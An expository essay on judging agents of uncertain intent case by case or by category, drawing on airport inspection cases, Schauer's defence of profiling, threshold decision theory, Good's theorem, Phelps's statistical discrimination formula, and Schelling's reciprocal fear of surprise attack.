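# Judging threats one by one or by category when intentions are uncertain

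## The two methods and how they differ

A guard at a gate has to decide whether to admit strangers, and usually cannot tell the few who mean harm from the majority who only want to pass through. Border officers, tax inspectors, judges, dog wardens and governments watching a neighbour's army face the same problem. Broadly, they can examine each case on its own evidence or treat every member of a class the same way. Examining each case takes time and skill, while a rule for the whole class is quick to apply but also affects members who mean no harm.

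On August 4, 2001, Jose Melendez-Perez, an immigration inspector at Orlando International Airport, interviewed a Saudi man who had flown in from London. Melendez-Perez recalled in *Statement of Jose E. Melendez-Perez* (2004) that the man's passport looked genuine and the databases held nothing against him. But the man had no return ticket and no hotel booking. He said that somebody was waiting for him upstairs, then that nobody was. He carried $2,800, and a one-way ticket home would have used up most of it. After an hour and a half of hostile answers, he refused to reply to questions under oath. Melendez-Perez recommended sending him back, and the man flew out the same day. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of the following month, names him as Mohamed al Kahtani and counts him among the "muscle", the men recruited to overpower crews and passengers. Inspectors had picked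 out only three of that group for a closer interview, and they let the other two in.

Kahtani was an agent with uncertain intentions that day, meaning the observer could not tell whether he was hostile or harmless. Such an agent can be a person, animal, state or machine. It is hostile if it would do harm when let through, and harmless otherwise, however alarming it looks. Melendez-Perez used individual assessment, which means deciding how to treat an agent from evidence about that agent. A blanket rule treats every member of a category alike, whatever else the observer knows about each. It can be harsh, such as turning back every Saudi at Orlando, or lenient, such as waving every Saudi through. The base rate, which is the share of a category that is hostile, was tiny among Saudis landing at Orlando, many of whom were families on their way to Disney World.

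The guard can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is acting against a harmless agent, as when an inspector sends one of those families home. A miss is failing to act against a hostile one, as when inspectors questioned and admitted the two men. Someone deciding whether to kill an apparent attacker in self-defence faces the same two risks, with a life at stake in each. Turning back everyone in a category prevents any misses within it but causes a false alarm for every harmless member, while admitting everyone prevents false alarms but misses every hostile member.

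When evidence about an agent is thin, the outcome also depends on the default, which is how the agent is treated until more evidence comes in. At Orlando the default was admission. An inspector who wanted to refuse a traveller had to substantiate the refusal, and supervisors were wary of complaints from the public and from Congress. A colleague warned Melendez-Perez that refusing a Saudi would mean trouble. His supervisor had to telephone a senior officer at home for approval because the inspectors could cite no specific ground for removal. Under the opposite default, the Saudi traveller would have had to establish his good faith, and saying nothing would have been enough to get him sent back.

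Melendez-Perez's interview is a single success that he recounted afterwards, so it doesn't prove what inspectors can do. No commission has heard from the harmless travellers who made an inspector uneasy and went home.

### Rule, formula and judgement

Arguments about rules and individual judgement often conflate three methods, of which the blanket rule is the simplest. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), some European football stadiums considered refusing all English spectators because a small minority of them were violent. A steward enforcing such a ban needs to know only whether each person is English, and nothing the person says can change the result.

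A fixed formula uses more facts. The US tax authority scores returns on features associated with dishonest filing, such as an occupation paid in cash or unusually aggressive deductions, as Stein describes in a review of *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, a book by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Two taxi drivers can get quite different scores, depending on what they put on their forms, but no official decides how much a large charitable deduction should count in each case. This method is called mechanical prediction, which means combining recorded facts about a case by a fixed formula instead of by a judge's discretion.

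The other method is open-ended judgement. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam drove off a ferry at Port Angeles, Washington, with a bomb in his car meant for Los Angeles airport. A computer check had already cleared his false identity. The customs agent Diana Dean asked him some routine questions and thought he was acting "hinky". He was fidgeting, sweating and avoiding eye contact. Schneier (2005), a security specialist, stresses in *Profiling* that no single sign gave Ressam away. Dean went by her overall impression, and a search of the car followed. She took him for a drug smuggler. Schneier finds that mistake the most interesting part of the story, because Dean stopped a kind of attack she was not looking for by acting on a general sense that something was wrong. The computerised profiles of the time could use only facts that were easy to record, like age or credit history.

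The formula is hard to classify. It uses evidence about the particular agent, so it is a form of individual assessment. But it also leaves no room for discretion, and that lack is much of what people dislike about rules. People who demand that officials "look at each case" may want them to use more facts, or may want a person free to weigh those facts. A formula meets only the first demand. Whether experts use their discretion well enough to beat a formula is an empirical question that has long been studied.

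### Schauer's argument that all assessment generalises

In his 2003 book, Schauer defends decisions by category against the view that judging individually is always better. If one of his arguments is right, individual assessment is much less individual than it looks.

A nervous traveller's sweat and fidgeting do no damage to anyone. They count against the traveller only because the guard believes that nervous people are more often hostile than calm people, and applies that belief about a class to one member of it. In a Harvard Gazette interview (*Schauer*, 2003), Schauer listed nervousness with paying cash for a ticket, flying one way and carrying little luggage as items in an airport profile. Melendez-Perez reasoned in much the same way in the Orlando interview. He was struck that the man did not know where he was going next, and explained that a hired killer is not told his route so that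 he has nothing to bargain with if caught. However good that inference was, it came from a generalisation about hired killers.

The same goes for every other item, from the missing hotel booking to the deep stare. Together the items form what Schauer called "simply an aggregate of stereotypes", a line that Liu and Liang (2020) quote and dispute in *What it means to respect individuality*. Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser take the point further in *Regulation by generalization*. They argue that even seeing rain involves an inference, from what looks like rain to rain, and that this inference rests on past experience of how far eyes can be trusted. Most people would contrast seeing rain with inferring it from open umbrellas outside an office window, and would call only the second indirect knowledge. The inference involved in seeing is easier to notice when the eyes are somebody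 else's, as with a witness in court.

Schauer distinguished generalisations with statistical support from spurious ones, such as the belief that Capricorns are self-confident. His argument is that if the guard's judgement of each traveller is itself built from generalisations, a blanket rule cannot be wrong merely because it generalises.

*Can Stereotyping, and Profiling, Ever Be Good Things?* (Herrington, 2004), a review of the book, points out that customs officers used rules of thumb well before anyone wrote a profile down. An experienced officer's open-ended judgement, or "sixth sense", is a profile that nobody has made explicit. Once a profile is written down, other people can check whether smugglers really do buy one-way tickets more often than other travellers, which is much harder to do with a hunch.

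All this seems right, but the methods still differ. The rule at the turnstile uses a single generalisation and ignores everything else. Melendez-Perez used perhaps a dozen, and could have dropped any of them if the man had given a sensible answer. A harmless traveller who matches one suspicious pattern will often not match the next, but only an observer who checks the next one will find out.

### The reply: evidence can differ in kind

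According to that rejoinder, the two methods differ only in degree. Several philosophers think there is a further difference, and Eidelson (2020) gives the clearest account of what it might be. In what he calls the thin sense, treating people as individuals means only sorting them into narrower classes using fuller information. Testing each dog for safety instead of banning certain breeds treats dogs as individuals in this sense. Schauer's argument holds here, because even the safety test applies to dogs and not to cats, so it too is a rule for a category.

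In the thick sense, treating someone as an individual means respecting them as a person who makes choices and whose life is partly the result of those choices. For Eidelson, this requires an observer to take seriously what the person has chosen to do and be, and to remember that they may yet choose otherwise. It therefore matters whether evidence comes from something the person did, even though an inspector needs generalisations to interpret it either way. Changing his story and refusing to name his contact were the Orlando man's own acts, unlike his being Saudi. Melendez-Perez told his colleague that he could not do his job with dignity if he refused people entry because of their nationality.

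Eidelson objects to letting statistics and inferences from unchosen traits crowd out what a person's own choices reveal, but he does not rule them out. The distinction between chosen and unchosen traits also does not neatly match the one between individual assessment and blanket rules. A traveller's sweating, for example, is evidence about that traveller in particular, even though nobody chooses to sweat. Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* raises a different difficulty. Locking a person up overrides their autonomy but does not seem to ignore their individuality, so autonomy and individuality cannot be the same thing. The thick sense also does not apply to dogs. The owner of a gentle pit bull covered by a breed ban can complain that the ban is inaccurate, but not that it disregards the dog's choices.

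Liu and Liang distinguish the two methods by why the evidence works. In their example, a flower seller in Shanghai mistakes a middle-aged white man and the young Chinese woman standing beside him for a couple. He might rely on a survey which found that such pairs in that shopping district usually are couples, or he might have overheard the man say "sweetie" to his daughter over a headset. He is wrong and generalises in both cases. But he can reasonably assume that this man uses the word with its usual meaning, whereas the survey only measures how often such pairs are couples and doesn't describe anything that explains this man's behaviour. By that test, a nervous manner is a borderline case. It is good individual evidence if the guard has reason to think this traveller is sweating from fear of discovery, but poor evidence if a fear of flying would explain it equally well.

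A newer version of the reply ties the difference to the question being decided. If a witness saw a young man run from a burgled house, a court has some reason to suspect a defendant who is a young man. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, argue that a table showing that young men commit more burglaries gives no such reason, even though the trait is the same in both cases and fits a great many people. The sighting is tied to the time and place of this burglary, while the table covers burglaries in general. They accept that the contrast matters less for forecasts, as when a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. A guard at a gate is mostly forecasting, so their distinction protects a harmless stranger there less than it protects a defendant from being convicted by profile.

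### What is left to choose

If every method relies on generalisation, an official setting a policy must choose how to generalise, including how fine to make the categories. Barocas (2019), in *Profiling and Particularity*, describes a scale with race, gender, age and dog breed at the coarse end. A guard can move towards the finer end by also considering a person's ticket, luggage and answers to questions. Finer categories are not always better, and Eidelson allows that testing every dog may not be worth the trouble if danger is concentrated in a few breeds and mistakes in either direction do little harm.

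The two methods also differ in who applies the categories. Florida law, as Schauer and Zeckhauser describe it, counts anyone holding more than 28 grams of cocaine as a trafficker, with no proof of any sale. Illinois requires proof of an intent to sell in each case, but its courts let a jury infer that intent from the quantity. A heavy user who was only stocking up is about equally likely to be convicted as a dealer in either state. The generalisation from quantity to dealing is the same, but Florida legislators made it in a public statute, while Illinois jurors make it in private. Schauer prefers rules largely because he distrusts people in the jurors' position. Schneier, with Dean in mind, would put more trust in a trained person, though he warns that officials who rely on superstition or follow a profile blindly can leave everyone less safe.

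The last part is whether an agent can rebut the presumption. Aristotle held that justice requires some escape for people whom a general rule catches by mistake. The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 1973, when it struck down a residency rule at the University of Connecticut, which charged out-of-state students more than three times the local fee. Anyone with an address outside the state during the year before enrolling counted as out-of-state for the whole degree, and students who had really moved to Connecticut had no way to prove it. The Court gave up the principle two years later, because nearly every law draws its categories imprecisely and few make exceptions. For example, a fifteen-year-old cannot get around a minimum driving age by proving that they are sensible.

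Allowing rebuttal turns a blanket rule into a default. A stadium that refuses English supporters unless they can show a clean record still starts from nationality, but it lets individual evidence change the decision. This helps harmless agents only if they can show that they are harmless, and hostile agents will try to show the same thing. Kahtani had ninety minutes and an interpreter to explain himself and was still refused entry at Orlando, but a man with a hotel booking and a better story might have been let in.

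## Decision theory: when examining each case is worth its cost

Whether a guard should admit a man with a hotel booking and a good story depends on how likely the man is to be hostile, and on how bad it would be to admit him if he is or turn him away if he isn't. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, combines these considerations by comparing the average harm from each option.

Suppose a stranger is hostile with probability p. Turning him away costs F, the cost of a false alarm, if he is harmless, so the average cost is (1 − p) × F. Letting him in costs M, the cost of a miss, if he is hostile, so the average cost is p × M. Turning him away is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

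p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the probability of hostility above which acting is better, on average, than not acting. It depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the guard should turn away a stranger who is 95% likely to be harmless.

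When there is no evidence about an individual, the guard's default should be to admit the person if the base rate is below the threshold and turn them away if it is above.

The guard has to estimate F and M, and may get them wrong because the two harms fall on different people. A false alarm mostly hurts the stranger. A guard who counts only a fifth of that harm will use a threshold of about 1% instead of 4.8%, and will shut out whole categories that should be let in. The inspectors at Orlando were instead under pressure to admit people, because they would have to answer any complaint about a refusal, while the harm from admitting a hijacker would fall on people they had never met.

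### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 strangers arrive at a gate and 20 of them are hostile, a base rate of 2%. Admitting a hostile stranger (a miss) is a loss of 100 units and excluding a harmless one (a false alarm) is a loss of 5, so the threshold for excluding someone is a 4.8% probability of hostility. A guard who knows only the base rate should therefore admit everyone, for a total loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000. Excluding everyone would prevent every miss but bring a loss of 980 × 5 = 4,900.

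Suppose the guard now has a test that flags 80% of hostile strangers and 10% of harmless ones. It flags 16 of the 20 hostile strangers and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. If the guard excludes everyone flagged, the four misses produce a loss of 400 and the 98 false alarms a loss of 490, for a total of 890. That is 1,110 less than the loss from admitting everyone, or 1.11 less per stranger, so testing is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 1.11 per case.

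The cost of an interview has to include the stranger's time as well as the guard's. If an interview costs the guard 0.80 and the person interviewed 0.40, the total is 1.20 and the guard should go back to admitting everyone. A better test would justify a higher cost, but even a perfect one could save no more than the 2,000 that admitting everyone costs, so at this base rate no examination is worth more than 2 per case.

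Of the 114 people the guard excludes, 98 are harmless, so a flagged stranger is only 14% likely to be hostile. Excluding them is still the better choice because 14% is well above the 4.8% threshold. A cleared stranger is 0.45% likely to be hostile, so the guard lets them in.

The likelihood ratio gives these figures more quickly. It is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears among hostile agents than among harmless ones. For a flag it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Before the test, the odds are 20 hostile to 980 harmless, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by 8, giving 8 to 49, a probability of 14%. A clear result has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 90%, or 2/9, and reduces the odds to 2 to 441.

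### Where a test cannot change the decision

The same test can be valuable for one category and useless for another. This table shows the losses from each policy per 1,000 strangers at different base rates, excluding the cost of the test.

| Base rate | Admit all | Exclude all | Exclude those flagged | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 300 | 4,985 | 559 | Admit all |
| 2% | 2,000 | 4,900 | 890 | Test |
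| 10% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 2,450 | Test |
| 30% | 30,000 | 3,500 | 6,350 | Exclude all |

If 0.3% of strangers are hostile, even a flagged stranger is only 2.4% likely to be hostile, which is below the threshold. If 30% are hostile, a stranger who isn't flagged is still 8.7% likely to be hostile, which is above it. In both cases, the result of the check doesn't change what the guard should do.

The limits follow from the likelihood ratios. A threshold of 4.8% equals odds of 1 to 20. A flag multiplies a stranger's odds by 8, so it can lift them over the threshold only if they start above 1 to 160, a base rate of about 0.6%. A clear result multiplies the odds by 2/9, so it can bring them below the threshold only if they start below 9 to 40, a base rate of about 18.4%. Outside that range, a blanket rule is best even if the test is free.

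This analysis comes from medicine. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two such limits for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. If the probability of illness is below the lower limit, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper limit, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. They also counted the risks of the test itself, which narrow the range between the limits. At the gate, a test that costs 1 per case is worth doing only for base rates between 1.9% and 14.3%, and a test that costs more than 3.33 is not worth doing at any base rate.

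The band moves when a miss does more harm. Suppose the loss from a miss is 2,000 instead of 100, while the base rate stays at 2%. The threshold falls to 0.25%, so a stranger with a clear result, who has a 0.45% chance of being hostile, is now too dangerous to admit. Excluding everyone leads to a loss of 4,900, while relying on the test leads to a loss of 8,490, nearly all of it from the four hostile strangers it fails to flag. This is the best argument for harsh blanket rules against rare but terrible threats, but it depends on how often the test misses. If the test flagged 95% of hostile strangers instead of 80%, the loss from relying on it would be 2,490, again lower than the loss from the blanket rule.

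Many tests give a score, and a guard can sometimes make such a test more suitable by moving the cut-off above which a stranger is flagged. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* points out that the two-limit model treats a test's error rates as fixed, and so recommends too little testing where the cut-off could move. Take the category with a base rate of 0.3%, where the test was useless. Suppose a stricter cut-off flags only 40% of hostile strangers but just 1% of harmless ones. Excluding those flagged then costs about 230 per 1,000 strangers, against 300 for admitting everyone.

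A second examination can also help if the guard is selective about whom to examine again. At a 2% base rate, suppose an interview has the same error rates as the first test, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Interviewing the 114 flagged strangers and excluding only those who fail again cuts the cost of errors from 890 to 769, so each interview is worth about 1.06. Interviewing the 886 who passed is worth nothing, because even those who then failed would be only 3.5% likely to be hostile, too low to justify excluding them. Independence matters because if two officers both react to the same sweating, the second examination adds no information.

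### Good's theorem on free evidence

In the table, excluding everyone flagged is sometimes worse than having no test, but the guard can always ignore a flag. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the decision-maker thinks each one is.

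In the screening example, at a base rate of 2%, the test flags 114 strangers and clears 886. Admitting the flagged group costs 1,600 and excluding it costs 490, while admitting the cleared group costs 400 and excluding it costs 4,410. A blanket rule therefore costs 2,000 if it admits everyone and 4,900 if it excludes everyone. A guard who uses the test results can exclude the flagged group and admit the cleared group, at a total cost of 890. Choosing separately for each group can't be worse than making one choice for both, because the guard is free to make the same choice twice.

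Ahmed and Salow make the same point about taxes in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximise total net income will do at least as well by picking the best tax regime for each American state as by imposing a single regime on all of them. Choosing case by case gains nothing only if one option is best whatever the evidence turns out to be, as it is for the guard outside the band.

Good was answering a puzzle about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the answer in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. In one of Hosiasson's examples, a card drawn from a full pack lies face down, so the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. A closer look reveals a mark on the back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Both figures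 are correct for the class of cards they describe. Hosiasson argued that someone placing repeated bets can expect to win at least as much by using the fuller description. This fits well with Schauer's argument that all assessment generalises, since marked cards are still a category.

A blanket rule can also ignore evidence that an official already has, such as a warning on a guard's screen. Good argued that consulting a record is itself an observation, so his proof should apply here even though it seems to be only about gathering new evidence. If looking at the screen takes almost no time or effort, the guard has a reason to look under the theorem.

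### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow stress that an observation is "free" only if it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. Few examinations at a real gate would qualify. The observation also must not change anything the outcome depends on. For example, prodding a nervous dog to see whether it bites can make it bite.

Good's theorem also depends on the decision-maker updating probabilities correctly and then choosing the best option. Suppose a guard turns away everyone the test flags, even in the category with a base rate of 0.3%. Losses in that category are then 559 per 1,000 strangers, compared with 300 without the test, so a supervisor who can't correct the habit would do better to take the test away. Much of the practical case for blanket rules rests on this risk that people will misuse evidence. A legislature that distrusts its officials can accept Good's theorem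 and still forbid them to consider some evidence.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can mislead even a careful observer. Their example is a clock with no markings, whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer can tell where it points only to within one place. A bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. Someone who hasn't looked thinks each has a 50% chance and buys neither. If the hand points at 53, looking leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the observer buys the bet on "even" and loses. Looking leads the observer to buy the losing bet at every position, so it is better not to look.

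The example works only if observers can't tell exactly what their own evidence is. An observer who knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand pointed at 53. Some philosophers deny that evidence can be hidden from the observer who has it, and others would say that a sensible observer gives more weight to the middle position. The problem may arise for a guard's impression of a face, which is hard to specify, but it doesn't arise for a test that plainly flags or clears each stranger.

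Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, replies that one of Schwarz's cases involves costly evidence and three others are versions of Newcomb's paradox, in which somebody has already predicted the choice and arranged the outcome to match. Schurz thinks advice about how to choose makes no sense if a past event has settled the choice. This dispute doesn't affect a guard who has an ordinary test and faces a stranger who hasn't predicted anything.

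*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that having more information cannot hurt a single person facing nature but can hurt a player in a game with others. This distinction matters for a guard at a gate because hostile strangers may change their behaviour once they know what the guard looks for, whereas the example keeps their behaviour fixed.

The theorem also guarantees a better result only on average, and only for the decision-maker. The test at the gate leaves 98 harmless people worse off than if everyone were admitted. Together they lose 490 so that others can avoid a larger loss.

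### Combining the individual with the group

Most evidence about an individual is imperfect, which raises the question of how much weight it should get against what the observer knows about the category. The economist Edmund Phelps gave a formula for this. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered an employer who cannot see an applicant's real skill but has a test score and knows the average for the applicant's group. The best estimate of the applicant's skill is:

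estimate = r × individual score + (1 − r) × group mean

The reliability of the score, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. The rest comes from luck and measurement errors. If real skill has a variance of 90 and errors add another 60, r is 90/150, or 0.6. The formula assumes that skill and errors both follow a bell curve, and that the errors average zero and are independent of skill.

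Suppose two applicants both score 70. One belongs to a group with an average of 50 and the other to a group with an average of 60. With r at 0.6, the employer should estimate their skill at 62 and 66. Lowering a good score follows from the errors in the test, though it may look like prejudice. In the group that averages 50, people with a real skill of 65 are more common than people with a real skill of 75. A score of 70 is therefore more likely to come from someone with a skill of 65 who scored too high than from someone with a skill of 75 who scored too low. The adjustment raises low scores for the same reason. Someone who scores 40 in the group that averages 60 gets an estimate of 48.

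The two methods are the extreme cases of this formula. If r is 0, the score is worthless and everyone gets the group mean, as under a blanket rule. If r is 1, the score is perfect and the group mean has no effect. Real tests nearly always fall in between, so the best estimate usually combines both kinds of evidence. Better tests give more weight to the individual's score. With r at 0.9, the same two applicants get 68 and 69.

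The guard at the gate combines group and individual evidence in a similar way, with the base rate in place of the group mean and the likelihood ratio in place of the score. A flagged stranger is 14% likely to be hostile if the base rate in their category is 2%, but only 2.4% likely if it is 0.3%. The guard should exclude the first and admit the second, even though both had the same test result. Any objection that this is unfair has to be a moral one, because the arithmetic is right.

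A test can also be less reliable for some groups than for others, perhaps because its designers tried it mainly on one group. Suppose two groups are equally skilled, with an average of 50 each, but r is 0.6 for one and only 0.3 for the other. A score of 70 then produces an estimate of 62 in the first group and 56 in the second. The lower reliability pulls estimates in the second group closer to the average, which hurts its strong candidates and helps its weak ones. The remedy is a better test, since the group averages are already equal.

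Sometimes direct evidence is good enough to make the category irrelevant. Schurz gives the example of a factory hiring someone to run a wood chipper, a job that needs physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so an applicant's sex is some evidence of how well they would do. But if the factory measures each applicant's strength, reliability and anything else that directly affects the work, knowing their sex adds nothing. If the measurements are incomplete, sex still carries some information. Using it will raise the average quality of the people hired, but the factory will pass over some strong women for weaker men. Some people would draw lots instead. Schurz thinks this usually makes matters worse, because it lowers the average quality and passes over better candidates more often. His solution is to collect more direct evidence, which works if the factory can afford it.

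### When to write a rule

The guard at the gate already had a test with known error rates. In practice, somebody has to work out what counts as suspicious, either once for everyone or again for each stranger. Kaplow (1992) analyses this choice for the law in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets out in advance what is allowed. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, an official decides this afterwards, when judging what someone has done. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more for officials to apply and for ordinary people to interpret.

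Whether a rule is worth writing therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose it costs 3,000 to study a problem and write a good rule. Applying the rule then costs 0.10 per case, while deciding a case from scratch costs 1. The rule saves 0.90 per case, so it recovers the initial cost after about 3,300 cases. A tax authority with millions of returns reaches that number quickly, but a government that faces an army massing on its border once in a generation never will.

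The choice also depends on how much the cases vary. If the rule fits some cases badly and its extra errors cost an average of 0.50 per case, it saves only 0.40 per case and breaks even after 7,500 cases. If the extra errors cost 0.90 or more, it never breaks even. Whoever writes the rule could add a provision for each kind of case, but studying every kind in advance can cost more than the rule saves. If there are 10,000 cases of 1,000 kinds, and each kind costs 30 to study, writing the rule would cost 30,000 and save 9,000. An official who waits for cases to arrive has to study only the kinds that occur.

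A rule makes more sense when cases are frequent and similar, and judgement when they are rare and varied. Ressam's arrival at Port Angeles was a rare case, and writing a rule in advance for every such possibility would hardly have been worthwhile. An office can also begin with judgement, then write a rule based on its own past decisions once it has seen enough similar cases.

Kaplow separates when the law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be detailed, like the formula for scoring tax returns, and a judge can be careless or consider only one fact. Critics of rules often mix the two questions by comparing a crude rule with a careful judge.

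Rules have a further advantage when people can easily find out how they apply. People are then more likely to comply, because they know what the law requires before they act. A traveller who knows that entry requires a return ticket can buy one, whereas an honest traveller who only has to satisfy the inspector may not know what to bring.

### Comparing the costs

These calculations can easily leave out delay and inconsistency. Examining 1,000 travellers for ninety minutes each, the length of the Orlando interview, would take 1,500 hours of an inspector's time and another 1,500 hours of the travellers' time, and nearly all of those travellers would be harmless. Delay can also cause a miss if a hostile agent can strike before the examination ends.

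Inconsistency is unfair to people whom another guard would have admitted, and it also raises the cost of errors. Suppose half the guards in the original example exclude flagged strangers and the other half admit them. The average cost for the flagged group is then 1,045 instead of 490, which raises the total from 890 to 1,445. But consistency alone doesn't ensure a low cost, since admitting everyone is consistent and costs 2,000.

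The table gives the costs of a blanket rule, a fixed formula and case-by-case judgement for 1,000 strangers at a base rate of 2%.

| Cost | Blanket rule | Fixed formula | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2,000 if it admits everyone, 4,900 if it excludes everyone | 890 with the test in the example; blind to any fact the formula leaves out | Depends on the official's skill; can use unforeseen facts, but can also misread them |
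| Examination | Almost nothing beyond checking who belongs to the category | Collecting and checking the listed facts; worth up to 1.11 per case in the example | Skilled time in every case |
| Delay | Very little | Short if the records already exist | Often long, and mostly borne by harmless agents |
| Inconsistency | None if officials apply the category alike | None if the recorded facts are the same | Can be large; adds 555 if half the guards ignore flags |
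| Drafting | Low for a crude rule, though somebody must estimate the base rate | High, because it needs data, a cut-off and revision | Low at the start, but officials repeat the work in each case |

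## Game theory: how agents respond to the method used

Real strangers, unlike those in the worked examples, react to the guard. A harmless stranger may panic when facing a guard who shoots early, and a hostile one may learn to avoid whatever the guard looks for. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, so it covers both reactions.

### The reciprocal fear of attack

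A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first to save himself. The householder can work this out, which gives him a reason to shoot first. The economist Thomas Schelling used this example to think about nuclear war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could end up in a fight neither wanted, purely because each feared the other's fear.

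A small game shows how that could happen. The table gives the results for one player, and the game is the same for the other.

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −10 |
| You strike | −3 | −6 |

Suppose the other player strikes with probability q. Waiting then costs 10q on average, and striking costs 3(1 − q) + 6q, which is 3 + 3q. Striking is cheaper when 10q is greater than 3 + 3q, which rearranges to:

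q > 3/7

That is about 43%, an action threshold like the guard's. But q depends on the other player's fear as well as their intentions, because a frightened player may strike even if they mean no harm.

Now suppose 5% of players are hostile and always strike, while the other 95% would prefer that nobody did. If the harmless players all wait, the chance of meeting a striker is 5%. A player who waits then loses 0.5 on average, compared with 3.15 for one who strikes, so waiting is better. If the harmless players all strike, the chance rises to 100%, and striking is better because it loses 6 rather than 10. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no player gains by departing alone. Harmless players lose twelve times as much in the second equilibrium, even though the share of hostile players is the same.

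The pattern they end up in depends on what harmless players expect of each other. If 5% of players are hostile, a harmless player should strike if it expects more than about 40% of the other harmless players to strike. If 30% are hostile, the threshold drops to 18%. Once hostile players make up more than 43%, peace is no longer an equilibrium.

Blanket suspicion can therefore provoke attacks that seem to justify it. If a government announces that it will treat every neighbour as an aggressor, even a harmless neighbour has good reason to strike first. In the violent equilibrium, harmless players strike as often as hostile ones, so a strike has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of hostility. In the same way, a shot on the stairs doesn't show whether the man who fired it came to kill or panicked.

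### How fear spreads

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980 edition) shows that fear does not build up between two calculating players as each worries about the other's worry. Schelling gave each player a known chance of attacking for no good reason, and assumed that both would otherwise hold back as long as peace was still best for both. With his payoffs, both players wait if each has a 20% chance of attacking this way. If one player's chance is 80%, the other has to strike in self-defence, the first foresees this, and both strike. The basic chance of attack either starts a fight by itself or has no further effect on what the players choose.

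The result depends heavily on this assumption, which selects the peaceful equilibrium whenever there is one. Schelling admits that the assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because somebody might then strike just to be safe.

If a burglar's nervousness makes a householder more nervous, and each is more likely to fire as he gets more nervous, the danger can grow well beyond its initial level. A warning system can have the same effect on governments that stay calm. A radar crew that demands less evidence will miss fewer attacks but mistake more seagulls for bombers, and any such mistake might lead to a real attack. When one side lowers its standard of evidence, the other side is in more danger and has a reason to lower its own. Each picks the standard that is best for itself, and both end up less safe. Schelling calculates that if the two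 sides are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical warning systems, they would do better with none.

The earlier advice to set a test's cut-off by weighing misses against false alarms needs qualifying, because a guard who follows it counts the direct harm of a false alarm but not the harm of making everyone else quicker to shoot. Schelling gives the example of two armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building. A figure in the corridor may be a burglar or the other watchman, and each watchman would be safer if both agreed to fire less readily. But neither can observe how long the other will really wait to be sure.

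A few hostile agents can do more damage when the harmless ones differ from each other. In the game above, every harmless player has a threshold of 3/7, so a 5% share of hostile players is not enough to reach it. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study states that decide whether to acquire new weapons and differ in how willing they are to do so. Suppose 2% of states arm whatever happens, and another 3% arm if there is at least a 2% chance that their neighbour will. Then 5% arm, which is enough to make states with a threshold of 5% arm too, and so on through states with higher thresholds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if states vary enough, universal arming is the only equilibrium, even though nearly every state would prefer that nobody armed.

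### Striking first at an unknown civilisation

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* takes this reasoning about as far as it will go. As Smith (2024) recounts in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, a sociologist in the novel assumes that every civilisation wants above all to survive, and that civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. The sociologist concludes that a civilisation should destroy any other it finds, however harmless it looks. This is a blanket rule with an action threshold of zero. It would make sense if attacking a harmless civilisation had no downside for the attacker, since any chance of hostility would then justify a strike.

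Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, built a computer simulation to test whether rational civilisations would behave like this. Each run has two civilisations whose technology grows at different speeds, and a more advanced civilisation can see and strike farther. At each step, one of the two, picked at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys the target if the target is weaker and within reach, and a destroyed civilisation loses 1 point. "Selfish" civilisations lose nothing by attacking. "Weakly universalist" ones would rather not destroy anybody, and lose 0.1 points for each attack. The two can't communicate, and each can estimate the other's strength only roughly.

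Attacks made up about half of all actions when they brought a reward, but were rare when they brought a penalty. Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilisation that thinks a weaker one may overtake it. The stronger civilisation always attacked if it was selfish. If it was weakly universalist and assumed its rival acted at random, it sometimes attacked, and did so more often the surer it was of falling behind. It never attacked if it was weakly universalist and assumed its rival was rational and shared its values.

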